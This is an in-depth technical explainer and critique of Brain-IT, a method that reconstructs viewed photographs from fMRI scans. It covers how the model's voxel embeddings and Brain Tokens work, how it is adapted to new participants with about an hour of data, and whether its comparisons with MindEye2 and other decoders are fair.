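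In each pass through the training data, the decoder trains on all the real examples and all 120,000 external photographs. Each external photograph is paired with the predicted response of one participant, drawn at random. More than 60% of the examples in a pass are therefore synthetic, with an average of about 15,000 per participant, compared with at most 9,000 real ones. The participant is redrawn for each photograph in every pass, so over 60 passes the decoder trains on the same photograph paired with the predicted responses of nearly all the participants.

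Each real training photograph comes with only one person's responses, while the synthetic data include the responses that different brains would probably have to the same photograph. These predicted responses may help the decoder learn to produce the same output for a photograph regardless of whose scan it is given.

The synthetic scans contain no new measurements, though. The encoder predicts them from what it learned on the same NSD training data that the decoder gets. They give the decoder more practice, with a much wider range of pictures and no scanner noise, but the decoder also learns the encoder's mistakes. If the encoder wrongly predicts that a voxel doesn't respond to faces, the synthetic examples will repeat that error thousands of times.

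Beliy and colleagues found some evidence that the predictions are realistic enough. They trained the decoder MindEye on participant 1's real scans, then gave it both real and predicted scans for about 1,000 test photographs. The reconstructions were about equally good. Their average score on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where lower is better, was 0.712 from real scans and 0.710 from predicted ones. SSIM was slightly better with the real scans (0.139 against 0.123). For this participant and this decoder, the predicted scans kept most of the usable information about the picture.

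### From voxels to Brain Tokens

The decoder itself is the Brain Interaction Transformer (BIT). A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, processes a set of vectors called tokens and uses attention to pass information between them. Tokens represent pieces of text in a language model, but each token in BIT, called a Brain Token, summarises the activity of a functional cluster.

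BIT gives each voxel a new embedding of 512 numbers. In this original training, the embeddings start from random values rather than the encoder's, because the numbers that help predict a voxel's response aren't the ones that help interpret it. Beliy and colleagues report that the trained embeddings are very different from the encoder's. The encoder's embeddings still determine which cluster each voxel belongs to.

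To process a scan, BIT multiplies each voxel's embedding **v***ⱼ* by its response *xⱼ*. A strong response gives a long vector, a response of zero gives a vector of zeros, and a below-average response reverses the vector's direction. (The responses are scaled so that zero is the voxel's average.) BIT then combines the vectors of all voxels in a cluster by attention. The query is the cluster embedding **c**, another 512 learned numbers, which all participants share. Leaving out some learned transformations and a scaling factor, the Brain Token is

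**t** = Σ *aⱼ* *xⱼ***v***ⱼ*, with *aⱼ* = exp(**c** · *xⱼ***v***ⱼ*) / Σ exp(**c** · *xᵢ***v***ᵢ*),

where both sums run over the voxels of that cluster in one person's brain.

A made-up example shows how two brains can produce similar tokens. Each embedding has two numbers instead of 512, and one cluster contains three voxels in person A and two in person B. The cluster embedding is (1, 0). Both people look at the same portrait.

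| Voxel | Response | Embedding | Response × embedding | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | 0.58 |
| A2 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.21 |
| A3 | 0.5 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.21 |
| B1 | 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.73 |
| B2 | 1 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0.27 |

For A1, the match with the cluster embedding is 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2. For A2 and A3 it is 1. The weight of A1 is therefore e² / (e² + e + e) = 7.39 / 12.83, or about 0.58, and the other two get 0.21 each. Adding up the weighted vectors gives the tokens:

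- Person A: 0.58 × (2, 1) + 0.21 × (1, 1) + 0.21 × (1, 0) ≈ (1.58, 0.79)
- Person B: 0.73 × (2, 1) + 0.27 × (1, 0.5) ≈ (1.73, 0.87)

The raw responses, (2, 1, 0.5) and (1, 1), have different numbers of entries, but the tokens have the same number and point in the same direction. B's token is about 10% larger in magnitude.

Now suppose both people look at an empty kitchen, and these voxels respond less than usual, with values of −1, −1 and −0.5 in person A and −0.5 and −1 in person B. Each voxel's match with the cluster embedding is now −1, so the weights are equal within each person, and both tokens are exactly (−1, −0.5).

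The example works because the embeddings make up for differences between the voxels. B1 responds half as strongly as A1 to the portrait, but its embedding is twice as long. The formula for the weights, called a softmax, also makes the token an average instead of a sum, so a person with more voxels in a cluster doesn't automatically get a larger token.

Real embeddings have to be learned, and no part of the training compares one person's tokens with another's. Everyone's tokens come to share a code because the same layers have to predict the right image features from all of them. If one person's tokens used a different code, these layers would predict the wrong features, the error would rise, and training would adjust that person's embeddings. MindEye2 arrives at a shared code for the same reason, but its code summarises the whole scan, while Brain-IT has a separate code for each of 128 clusters.

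With about 40,000 voxels, each participant has around 20 million embedding numbers in BIT. That is a lot, though fewer than the 53 to 74 million in MindEye2's map for one person. The embeddings are the only part of BIT specific to one person, so Brain-IT has to fit them for someone new.

For each training example, BIT draws 15,000 of the 40,000 voxels at random. It can draw the same voxel more than once, so it ends up with about 12,500 different ones. This saves memory. It also makes overfitting harder, because BIT can't rely on the noise in a few particular voxels when most voxels are missing from each example. A Brain Token can average over however many voxels are available, so it can handle a changing selection, which a network with a fixed list of inputs would struggle to do.

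### From Brain Tokens to image features

At this stage, each Brain Token contains information from only one voxel cluster. BIT has to combine the tokens to predict picture features, because a cluster that responds to faces may not indicate where the face is, and one that responds to edges in the upper left doesn't indicate whether those edges belong to a face or a clock.

BIT does this with a second set of vectors, called query tokens. Each is responsible for one output feature. In the version of BIT that predicts CLIP features there are 256 of them, one for each patch of the picture in a 16-by-16 grid. The query tokens first collect information from the Brain Tokens by attention. Five further blocks follow, and each has two steps:

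- The Brain Tokens exchange information with each other, so that what one cluster contributes can depend on the activity of the others.
- The query tokens collect information from the updated Brain Tokens and refine their predictions.

A final layer converts each query token to the size of the feature it predicts, which for CLIP is 1,664 numbers.

Beliy and colleagues argue that this lets information pass directly from parts of the brain to parts of the picture. In much of the visual cortex, neighbouring patches of tissue respond to neighbouring places in view. NSD participants looked at the centre of each photograph, so each place in their view always matched the same place in the photograph. The query token for the upper-left corner can therefore learn to draw mostly on clusters that respond to the upper left. MindEye2 first passes all of this information through a single list of 4,096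 numbers.

The argument is plausible, but the comparison with MindEye2 doesn't isolate the effect of this part of the design, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

The query tokens can be used for tasks other than predicting image features. *Brain-IT-VQA* (Beliy, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2026) builds on BIT to answer questions about the picture a person was looking at.

### From image features to a picture

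Brain-IT trains one BIT model for the low-level branch, which makes the rough draft, and another for the semantic branch, which guides the diffusion model.

The low-level branch predicts features from five VGG layers, computed on a small version of the photograph, 112 pixels on a side. There are 56² + 55² + 28² + 14² + 7² = 7,190 feature tokens in total, most of them for the early layers, which describe fine detail. To save memory, each training example uses a random 1,232 of them. The loss is InfoNCE, a contrastive loss, which rewards a prediction for being closer to the correct feature than to other candidates:

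loss = −log [ exp(*s*(**p**, **f**) / *τ*) / Σ exp(*s*(**p**, **f***ᵢ*) / *τ*) ],

where **p** is the prediction, **f** the correct feature, *s* a measure of similarity and *τ* a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between candidates. The sum runs over the correct feature and the alternatives.

VGG converts pictures into features, not features into pictures, so Brain-IT searches for a picture whose VGG features match the predicted ones. Searching over individual pixels could produce a picture that matches the features but looks like static. Brain-IT avoids this with a technique called Deep Image Prior, which adjusts the weights of an untrained convolutional network for 2,000 steps until the VGG features of its output picture are close to the predicted ones. Convolutional networks build a picture from small filters that they apply across the whole image, so they produce smooth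 areas and clear edges more easily than random noise.

This network was not trained on photographs, so it can't fill gaps in the scan with a typical giraffe or kitchen as a diffusion model would. The draft is blurry, but its layout and colours come mostly from the predicted features.

The semantic branch trains in two stages. In the first, BIT learns to predict the CLIP features of the photograph the person saw, and the loss is the squared difference between predicted and true features. In the second, BIT trains together with the diffusion model, which is the one Scotti and colleagues adapted for MindEye2. The training procedure adds noise to the true photograph, and the diffusion model has to work out what the noise was, with the help of BIT's output:

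loss = ‖**ε** − **ε̂**(**z**, BIT(**x**))‖²,

where **ε** is the noise, **ε̂** the model's estimate, **z** the noisy picture and **x** the scan. In this stage BIT's output no longer has to match CLIP. The two networks can settle on any features that help to reproduce the picture. That could be useful when parts of the CLIP description are impossible to read from a scan, because the diffusion model can learn to depend on them less.

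To reconstruct a picture, Brain-IT enlarges the draft to 256 pixels on a side, adds a moderate amount of noise and lets the diffusion model remove it over 38 steps, guided by the semantic features. There is enough noise for the model to change the draft noticeably, but not so much that the layout is lost. A second diffusion model then cleans up textures and details such as eyes, as in MindEye2.

The branches complement each other. In tests with all 40 hours of data, the semantic branch alone had a pixel correlation of 0.336 and a CLIP score of 95.2%. Starting the semantic branch from the draft raised these to 0.386 and 96.4%. The draft alone had a CLIP score of 85.8%. The reason a blurry draft improves the CLIP score is less obvious, but Beliy and colleagues observe that the draft often corrects the content as well as the layout, perhaps because shape and colour narrow down what an object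 can be.

### What the training costs

The researchers set aside 10% of the training examples to choose settings and to decide which version of each model to keep. They report the following training times on Nvidia H100 processors:

| Model | Passes through the data | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level branch | 60 | 12 hours on one H100 |
| Semantic branch, first stage | 60 | 8 hours on one H100 |
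| Semantic branch, second stage | 10 | 10 hours on four H100s |

The total is 12 + 8 + 40 = 60 processor-hours. The encoder needs about another day on a single Quadro RTX 8000, an older and slower processor. It also has to predict the synthetic scans, which would take about 13 hours for 120,000 photographs and eight participants at the reported 50 milliseconds per picture.

These figures don't include the training of DINOv2, CLIP, VGG and the diffusion models, which Brain-IT uses pretrained. They also don't include collecting the brain data, which took far more effort than training Brain-IT on it. The 213,000 picture viewings in NSD correspond to 284 one-hour sessions in a 7-tesla scanner.

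## What is trained when a new person is added?

To add a new participant, Beliy and colleagues train only that person's voxel embeddings, with one set in the encoder and one in each of the two BIT models. The rest of Brain-IT stays frozen, including the cluster embeddings, the attention layers and the diffusion model. In MindEye2, the shared network also continues to train on the new person's data.

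Frozen layers still take part in training. Each step runs a scan through the whole decoder, measures the error in the output, and works backwards through the layers to find how each embedding should change to reduce that error, then updates only the embeddings. Results for the original participants stay exactly the same because adding someone new doesn't change any of the numbers those results depend on.

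### The procedure

In an appendix to the October 2025 preprint, Beliy and colleagues describe a procedure that comes down to five steps:

1. Adapt the encoder to the new person by fitting an embedding of 256 numbers for each of about 40,000 voxels.
2. Use these embeddings to assign each voxel to one of the existing clusters.
3. Use the same embeddings as starting values for the decoder's voxel embeddings.
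4. Predict the new person's responses to photographs without scans, using the adapted encoder.
5. Train the decoder's voxel embeddings on the real and synthetic scans together.

In step 2, each new voxel presumably goes to the cluster most likely to have produced its embedding under the mixture model from the original training. The later steps don't revise this assignment, so if a poor embedding from the encoder puts a voxel in the wrong cluster, the decoder can only adjust what that voxel contributes to the cluster's Brain Token.

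Step 4 is fairly quick, at about 100 minutes for 120,000 photographs.

Step 5 has the same two stages as the original training. In the original second stage, BIT and the diffusion model could adjust to each other. In step 5, both are frozen and only the new embeddings are trained, so these embeddings have to produce features that the diffusion model can already use.

### Fitting the encoder

The encoder needs about 10 million new numbers, 256 for each of about 40,000 voxels. Once the shared test pictures are set aside, a one-hour session provides about 675 responses from every voxel to around 500 different pictures, so each voxel has several hundred measurements to determine its 256 numbers.

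Freezing the shared weights also makes the problem simpler. The encoder's last step adds up (**e** · **u***ᵢ*) *vᵢ* over all picture features, and this can be rewritten as

predicted response = **e** · **h**, with **h** = Σ *vᵢ* **u***ᵢ*.

Here **h** is a list of 256 numbers that the frozen network computes. If **h** depended only on the picture, finding **e** would be ordinary linear regression. But **h** also depends somewhat on the voxel, because the voxel's embedding determines which parts of the picture count, so training has to adjust **e** in small steps.

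Suppose embeddings have just two numbers, and the frozen network turns a portrait into **h** = (2, 0) and an empty kitchen into **h** = (0, 1). If a voxel responds to the portrait with 1 and to the kitchen with −0.5, its embedding must be (0.5, −0.5), since 0.5 × 2 = 1 and −0.5 × 1 = −0.5. If a photograph of people in a kitchen gives **h** = (2, 1), the predicted response is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, although the person never saw that photograph. Two pictures were enough because the network had already learned from other people's data how to turn a picture into **h**.

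Real responses are noisy, so the fit needs more measurements than unknowns, or some other constraint. Describing a voxel may take fewer than 256 numbers, which would constrain the fit. In the test of different embedding sizes, 64 numbers predicted participant 1's responses almost as well as 256.

### Testing the encoder on new people and scanners

In *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains*, Beliy and colleagues tested this part of the procedure separately. They trained the encoder on NSD participants 2 to 7, froze it, and then fitted only the voxel embeddings of a new person. They did this for NSD participant 1 and for one person from each of two older datasets, which were recorded on scanners with weaker magnetic fields. For comparison, they also trained an encoder from scratch on the new person's data alone.

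| New person | Scanner | Pictures | Training examples available | Voxels | Improvement over the separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSD participant 1 | 7 tesla | Colour photographs | 9,000 | About 40,000 | At least 77%, for any number of examples |
| fMRI-on-ImageNet participant 3 | 3 tesla | Natural images from ImageNet | 1,200 | About 5,000 | At least 84% with all the examples |
| Vim1 participant 1 | 4 tesla | Greyscale images in a circular black mask | 1,750 | 7,000 | About 45% with all the examples |

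The improvement is in the median correlation between predicted and measured responses. For NSD participant 1, the adapted encoder did better with 100 examples than the separate encoder did with all 9,000. The gap was similar for participant 8, whose responses are the hardest in NSD to predict.

They repeated each test five times with different random starting values and different samples of the training data. The adapted encoder's advantage was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with 100 examples from the 4-tesla dataset (*p* = 0.17). These repeats show that the results don't depend on a lucky choice of pictures. But each set of repeats used one person's data, so they don't measure how much the benefit varies from person to person.

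The 77% figure probably overstates what the encoder gained from other people's data. Joint training on all eight participants raised participant 1's correlation by only about 7%, to about 0.52, so the same encoder trained on participant 1 alone must have reached about 0.49. A 77% improvement on that would be about 0.86, far above the joint encoder's 0.52. The separate encoder in the transfer test was therefore probably a weaker design. In their notes on the statistics, the researchers call it the "baseline model", the name they use elsewhere in the paper for an older encoder.

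If so, part of the 77% comes from a better architecture. The other result shows that 100 examples can produce a useful set of embeddings, even though each voxel then has fewer measurements than unknowns. We can't conclude from it that 100 examples are as good as 9,000 for the same encoder.

The frozen weights were trained only on 7-tesla scans of people looking at colour photographs, yet they helped to predict 3-tesla scans and responses to greyscale images in older datasets. In another experiment, training on NSD and the older datasets together also improved predictions for the older ones.

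However, the voxels in the older datasets were a favourable selection. For Vim1, the researchers kept the 7,000 voxels with the highest signal-to-noise ratios, calculated from repeated viewings of the same pictures. All of these experiments predicted scans from pictures, so they don't test whether the decoder can be adapted to a 3-tesla scanner.

### Fitting the decoder

The decoder is much harder to fit. Each of the two BIT models has about 20 million embedding numbers for the new person, or 40,000 for each of the roughly 500 pictures. The decoder whose billion parameters Xia and colleagues counted has about the same ratio of parameters to pictures, but it was trained on a full set of scans.

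The decoder also has no direct measurement of what each voxel should contribute, whereas the encoder's prediction for a voxel can be compared with that voxel's response. The decoder's error depends on all the voxels at once, and many combinations of embeddings give the same result.

Suppose a cluster contains two voxels with equal attention weights, and both respond to a portrait with 1. The frozen layers need the token (1, 0) to recognise a portrait. The voxels could both have the embedding (1, 0), but they could also have (5, 3) and (−3, −3), because the average is again (1, 0). Now let noise raise the first voxel's response to 1.2:

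- With the first pair of embeddings, the token becomes (1.1, 0).
- With the second pair, it becomes (1.5, 0.3).

Both solutions fit the original scan perfectly, but the second greatly amplifies the noise. With 40,000 voxels and 500 pictures, a huge number of solutions fit perfectly but amplify the noise this way, and training has to avoid them.

In the preprint, Beliy and colleagues attribute the efficient adaptation to the frozen layers, which limit what the embeddings can express. They don't report one-hour tests that leave out the freezing, the starting values or the synthetic scans, so what follows is inferred from the design.

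#### Frozen shared weights

The shared layers are frozen, so the new person's Brain Tokens have to fit an existing code. If these layers could change as well, both the embeddings and the layers that process them would have to be learned from the same 500 pictures.

Clustering then divides the problem into smaller parts. Suppose we knew the ideal token for every picture, and the attention weights were fixed. Each of the token's 512 numbers would be a weighted sum of the responses in one cluster:

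*t* = *a*₁*x*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂*v*₂ + … + *aₙxₙvₙ*,

where *vⱼ* is the corresponding number in voxel *j*'s embedding. With about 300 voxels in an average cluster, that would be 300 unknowns and 500 pictures. In MindEye2, each number in the common code is a weighted sum of at least 13,000 voxels.

The ideal tokens aren't known. Training only has the picture's features, which the frozen layers compute from all 128 tokens together. Even 300 unknowns would be hard to estimate from 500 noisy scans, and some clusters are larger than average. Freezing the layers makes the task easier, but it is probably still too hard.

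#### The starting values

Training changes the embeddings in small steps that follow patterns in the scans. If two solutions fit the scans about equally well, training does little to move the embeddings from one to the other, so they tend to stay close to where they started. Random starting values would therefore leave a lot of randomness in the finished embeddings. Starting values from the encoder at least give similar voxels similar embeddings, which makes large opposite values like (5, 3) and (−3, −3) less likely.

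The random selection of voxels should also help, assuming the adaptation keeps this part of the original training. Each voxel appears in only about 31% of examples, so BIT would often draw the first voxel in the portrait example without the second. The token would then be (5, 3) instead of (1, 0), and this large error would push training towards embeddings for the two voxels that also work separately.

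#### The synthetic scans

The synthetic scans give the decoder far more examples than the hour in the scanner did. The preprint doesn't give the number of synthetic scans used for the adaptation. If they cover the same 120,000 photographs as in the original training, the scans of 500 real pictures would make up only about 0.4% of the examples in each pass, whereas nearly 40% of the examples in the original training were real.

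In that case, most of what the decoder learns about the new person comes through the encoder. The hour of scans determines 256 numbers for each voxel, and the synthetic scans help convert them into the 512 numbers that the decoder needs. This may be the main reason why so little data is enough, but it also means that the encoder's accuracy for the new person largely limits the decoder's. The real scans are still useful because they contain noise that the synthetic ones lack, so they can train the decoder to rely less on unreliable voxels.

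Some evidence suggests that synthetic scans help even when real data are plentiful. In *Brain-IT-VQA*, Beliy and colleagues removed them from training, and the accuracy of the answers for participant 1 fell from 57.0% to 53.2% on a standard set of questions about photographs. They trained that model on the full NSD data and didn't adapt it to a new participant.

### Details missing from the preprint

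The appendix gives the order of the steps, but several details that could affect the one-hour result are missing from the preprint.

#### Who was in the original training

Beliy and colleagues don't list the participants they trained on before each one-hour test. A strict test would leave the new person out of the encoder, the clustering, both BIT models and the joint training with the diffusion model. Since participants 1, 2, 5 and 7 each took a turn as the new person, this would normally require several versions of the whole system. The researchers probably did leave the new person out, since they call that person a "new subject" and clearly did so in the encoder experiments, but the preprint doesn't confirm it for each component.

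Including the new person in the clustering would probably make little difference, because they contribute only about an eighth of the voxels and the clusters describe general kinds of response. Training the frozen BIT layers on all 40 hours of the person's scans would matter more, because those layers could have adjusted to the person's particular responses, and discarding the old voxel embeddings wouldn't undo that.

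#### How 256 numbers become 512

The preprint doesn't explain how the encoder's 256 numbers per voxel provide starting values for the decoder's 512. The simplest solution would be to use an encoder with 512 numbers per voxel, which predicts responses just as well. Another option would be to repeat the 256 numbers, much as the researchers repeat short VGG features to reach a length of 512.

The mismatch between the encoder's and decoder's embedding spaces is a bigger problem than the difference in length. A frozen decoder trained from random starting values, as in the original training, would be fitted to its own embedding space. Similar voxels would still have similar embeddings if the encoder's values were copied, but the decoder would initially process them incorrectly.

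There are at least two ways to avoid this problem. In the version used for adaptation, the original participants' decoder embeddings could also start from their encoder embeddings, which would keep the two codes closer. Or the researchers could use the original participants' voxels, which have both kinds of embedding, to learn how to convert one to the other. A conversion would give the new person a much better start than copying, so anyone trying to reproduce the result would need to know which method the researchers used.

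#### Which hour

Scotti and colleagues used each participant's first session for MindEye2. Beliy and colleagues don't say whether they did the same or sampled an hour of data from all 40 sessions. They sampled the training data at random in the encoder experiments, so either is possible.

A random sample would make the test easier, because it would include scans from many different days. A real newcomer with one hour of data would have scans from only one day.

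It is unclear whether Brain-IT was trained on responses to single viewings or on averages over repeated viewings. It takes its voxel selection from a version of NSD prepared for the 2023 Algonauts challenge, a competition to predict brain responses. That version provides one response per picture, averaged over its viewings. Beliy and colleagues count about 73,000 picture-scan pairs in NSD, which matches the number of pictures and not the 213,000 viewings, so they may have trained on averages too. If the one-hour test also used averages, 500 pictures with three viewings each would represent 1,500 viewings, or two hours of scanning spread over several sessions. The responses would also be less noisy than those from a single session.

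#### Why 15 minutes is 450 samples

Beliy and colleagues put the 15-minute result on their conference poster. The preprint doesn't explain why it counts 450 samples in those 15 minutes, when NSD's schedule allows only about 188.

A simple mistake could explain the difference. Fifteen minutes is 900 seconds, so the figure of 450 would be right if a new picture appeared every two seconds instead of every four. If the researchers used this rate to choose the data, and each sample was an average of three viewings, the 15-minute test used 1,350 viewings, or 108 minutes of scans. But it's also possible that only the number in the appendix is wrong and the test used the right amount of data.

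Adapting to a new person would still take far less than 40 hours of data, even if each of the 1,800 samples were an average of three viewings. That would be 5,400 viewings, or about seven one-hour sessions. But needing seven hours would be a much less striking result than needing one, and it wouldn't be a fair comparison with MindEye2's single session.

### The public code

The code for adapting Brain-IT to a new person could answer most of these questions, but it was still missing in June 2026. Beliy and colleagues had published scripts for joint training and for reconstructing pictures, but their instructions included no script for adding a new person. The project's roadmap listed "full training code and configs" for adapting Brain-IT to new participants or datasets, along with trained model checkpoints and scripts for preparing the NSD data.

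Other researchers could follow the joint training with the scripts available at that point, but they would have had to write the adaptation code themselves. They would also have had to choose the starting values, the mix of real and synthetic scans, and which hour of data to use. Any of these choices could change the scores.

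## How good are the reconstructions after one hour?

With one hour of data from the new person, Brain-IT has an average CLIP score of 93.0%. MindEye2 needed 40 hours to reach the same score, and with one hour it gets 79.2%. Beliy and colleagues call their one-hour results "comparable" to those of earlier decoders trained on 40 hours. These are the averages over participants 1, 2, 5 and 7 (for EfficientNet and SwAV, lower is better):

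| Score | Brain-IT, 1 hour | MindTuner, 1 hour | MindEye2, 1 hour | Brain-IT, 40 hours | MindTuner, 40 hours | MindEye2, 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixCorr | 0.331 | 0.224 | 0.195 | 0.386 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| SSIM | 0.473 | 0.420 | 0.419 | 0.486 | 0.421 | 0.431 |
| Alex(2) | 97.1% | 87.8% | 84.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 96.1% |
| Alex(5) | 98.6% | 93.6% | 90.6% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Inception | 94.4% | 84.8% | 81.2% | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
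| CLIP | 93.0% | 83.5% | 79.2% | 96.4% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| EfficientNet | 0.648 | 0.780 | 0.810 | 0.564 | 0.612 | 0.619 |
| SwAV | 0.370 | 0.440 | 0.468 | 0.320 | 0.340 | 0.344 |

With one hour of data, Brain-IT beats the other methods on every score, usually by a lot. The 40-hour version of Brain-IT does better still on every score, but the two versions differ in more than the amount of data. In the 40-hour version, the whole network trained on the person's scans along with everyone else's, while the one-hour version fits only the person's voxel embeddings.

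### Is "comparable" the right word?

With one hour of data, Brain-IT does better than 40-hour MindEye2 on PixCorr, SSIM and Alex(2), ties with it on Alex(5) and CLIP, and does worse on Inception, EfficientNet and SwAV. It does better than 40-hour MindTuner on the same three metrics and worse on the other five, though only by 0.2 points on Alex(5) and 0.8 on CLIP.

Beliy and colleagues list ten earlier decoders trained on the full data. Brain-IT with one hour of data beats all ten on PixCorr, SSIM and Alex(2), so it reproduces the layout of the pictures better. It does less well on content, beating five of the ten on Inception but only two on CLIP. NeuroVLA has the highest CLIP score of the ten, at 97.5%, which is higher even than Brain-IT's with 40 hours, but its reconstructions match the layout much less well (a PixCorr of 0.265).

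"Comparable" is therefore a reasonable description of the scores as a whole, although several older decoders trained on 40 hours of scans are still better at getting the content right.

The CLIP percentages are easier to interpret as ranks. Using the formula from the first section, the true photograph's average place among the 1,000 test photographs is:

| Decoder | 1 hour | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
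| Brain-IT | 71st | 37th |
| MindTuner | 166th | 63rd |
| MindEye2 | 209th | 71st |

After one hour of data, on average about 70 wrong photographs match a Brain-IT reconstruction better than the right one does, compared with 208 for MindEye2. The other 39 hours are still worth having, since they would roughly halve Brain-IT's number, to 36, but MindEye2 depends on them more, and its number falls by two thirds.

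### Fifteen minutes, thirty minutes and one hour

Beliy and colleagues also adapted Brain-IT to participant 1 with less than an hour of data. Scotti and colleagues published MindEye2's scores for each participant separately, which makes it possible to compare the two decoders on the same person:

| Score | Brain-IT, 15 minutes | Brain-IT, 30 minutes | Brain-IT, 1 hour | MindEye2, 1 hour | MindEye2, 40 hours |
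|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixCorr | 0.336 | 0.378 | 0.396 | 0.235 | 0.374 |
| SSIM | 0.476 | 0.480 | 0.484 | 0.428 | 0.439 |
| Alex(2) | 97.6% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 88.0% | 97.8% |
| Alex(5) | 98.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 93.3% | 99.1% |
| Inception | 90.7% | 94.3% | 95.9% | 83.6% | 96.2% |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 93.3% | 94.7% | 80.8% | 93.6% |
| EfficientNet | 0.706 | 0.652 | 0.619 | 0.798 | 0.609 |
| SwAV | 0.404 | 0.372 | 0.348 | 0.459 | 0.338 |

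With 15 minutes of data, Brain-IT beats MindEye2 with an hour on all eight scores. The true photograph ranks 88th on average by CLIP features, compared with 193rd for MindEye2. Its average rank improves to 68th with 30 minutes and 54th with an hour.

The preprint also claims that reconstructions from less than an hour of data are comparable to those of earlier decoders trained on 40 hours. With 30 minutes of data, this is roughly true for participant 1. Brain-IT is slightly ahead of 40-hour MindEye2 on PixCorr, almost level on CLIP, and somewhat behind on Inception, EfficientNet and SwAV. With 15 minutes, Brain-IT is behind on every score except SSIM, and by more than five points on Inception. The conference poster by Beliy and colleagues describes reconstruction from 15 minutes of data as "faithful", which fits the layout scores better than the content scores.

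Participant 1 is also a favourable choice. This person's one-hour scores are above the four-person average, so the other three must be below it. If both tables describe the same run, the average CLIP score of participants 2, 5 and 7 is

(4 × 93.0 − 94.7) / 3 ≈ 92.4%,

and the same calculation gives a PixCorr of about 0.31, compared with 0.396 for participant 1. Beliy and colleagues don't give one-hour scores for these three people individually. In MindEye2's one-hour results, participant 7 was clearly the hardest to decode, with a CLIP score of 74.3% when the other three were between 79% and 83%. Brain-IT may have a similar weak spot that the average doesn't show. The 15- and 30-minute results come from participant 1 alone, and other people would probably score lower.

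### Is the comparison fair?

Beliy and colleagues took the other decoders' scores from publications instead of running those decoders themselves. This is common in the field, but it means the systems may differ in ways unrelated to their design.

#### The test pictures

Some older papers tested on 982 of the shared photographs because NSD's last three sessions weren't public yet. Brain-IT was tested on all 1,000. According to Beliy and colleagues, five of the ten earlier decoders were tested on the smaller set, including NeuroVLA, MindBridge and UMBRAE, but not MindEye2 or MindTuner.

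The effect is small in any case. Suppose a decoder scores 95% on 982 reconstructions and does no better than chance on the 18 that are missing. Its score on all 1,000 would be

(982 × 95% + 18 × 50%) / 1,000 ≈ 94.2%.

Even this extreme case changes the score by less than one point.

#### The voxels

The inputs differ much more. Brain-IT uses about 40,000 voxels per person, while MindEye2 uses 13,000 to 16,000. The extra voxels could contain information that MindEye2 isn't given, in which case part of Brain-IT's lead would come from them rather than from its architecture. They could also mostly add noise, and Brain-IT has to fit more embeddings from the same hour of data because of them. Training both decoders on the same voxels would show whether the extra ones explain part of the lead, but Beliy and colleagues don't report such a test.

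#### Repeated viewings

MindEye2 reconstructed each test picture from brain scans averaged over three viewings. Brain-IT probably did too, although Beliy and colleagues don't say so. If it used single viewings instead, its lead would be more impressive.

Averaging helps a great deal. Allen and colleagues' figure of 36% for the picture's share of a voxel's variation applies to averages of three viewings. Let *S* be the variance due to the picture and *N* the noise variance in a single viewing. If the noise is independent from one viewing to the next, averaging divides it by three, so

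*S* / (*S* + *N*/3) = 0.36, which gives *N* ≈ 5.3 *S*.

For a single viewing, the picture's share is then *S* / (*S* + *N*), or about 16%. Reconstructing a picture from a single viewing would be considerably harder than the task in these tests.

Real-time reconstruction may have only a single viewing to work from. *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026) describes a test in which a pretrained decoder was fine-tuned on participant 1's first session, then reconstructed 50 pictures from the first viewing of each. Its slowest and most accurate version had a CLIP score of 78.5%, close to the 80.8% of one-hour MindEye2 with averaged scans. The test used few pictures and a different set-up, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy Brain-IT would lose with single viewings.

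#### The size of the hour

The most serious doubt is how much data Brain-IT's "hour" contains. Based on the sample counts discussed in the previous section, the "15-minute" model could have used as much as 108 minutes of scans, and the "one-hour" model about seven hours.

Even if Brain-IT's 15-minute result took 108 minutes of scans, its CLIP score of 91.3% is far above the 80.8% that MindEye2 reached with 60 minutes. A smaller version of MindEye2 that trained only on participant 1's scans needed ten sessions to reach 90.5%. So Brain-IT probably outperforms earlier decoders when data is limited, regardless of how the researchers counted the hour.

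The claim that Brain-IT matches decoders trained on 40 hours of data is less certain. In the worst case, the 15-minute scores would be the closest available to a true one-hour result, and seven of those eight scores are worse than those of MindEye2 trained on 40 hours of data.

#### Chance and selection

The published Brain-IT scores have no error bars, so the exact tie with MindEye2 at 93.0% shouldn't be taken too literally. *Moving Beyond Diffusion* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2025) gives an error margin of about 0.4 points for the CLIP score of its own decoder, MindHier, so a difference of that size between two systems may not be meaningful. Brain-IT's 13.8-point lead over MindEye2 when both use one hour of data is far too large to explain this way.

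Image generators produce different pictures from different starting noise, so researchers can also improve their scores by generating several and keeping the best. Zhang and colleagues did this with four candidates per scan, which raised MindHier's CLIP score from 95.0% to 96.4%. Scotti and colleagues kept MindEye2's first picture. Beliy and colleagues mention no selection step for Brain-IT.

Brain-IT starts from the diffusion model that Scotti and colleagues made for MindEye2, so its lead over MindEye2 doesn't come from a newer image generator. However, Brain-IT does train that model further.

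### Harder tests and failures

Beliy and colleagues report the stricter test, picking the right photograph out of 1,000, only for the full data from participant 1. Brain-IT succeeded 39.3% of the time, MindEye2 23.8% and MindTuner 23.1%. The researchers also scored the same reconstructions on two other measures. On a colour version of SSIM, Brain-IT scored 0.472 and MindEye2 0.383. On LPIPS, the measure of visual difference where lower is better, Brain-IT scored 0.596 and MindEye2 0.624.

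Brain-IT's one-hour result on the 1,000-way test can't be inferred from its two-way score. With full data, MindTuner has a higher average CLIP score than MindEye2 but is slightly worse at picking the exact photograph. So although one-hour Brain-IT and 40-hour MindEye2 have the same average CLIP score, they could still differ considerably on the 1,000-way test.

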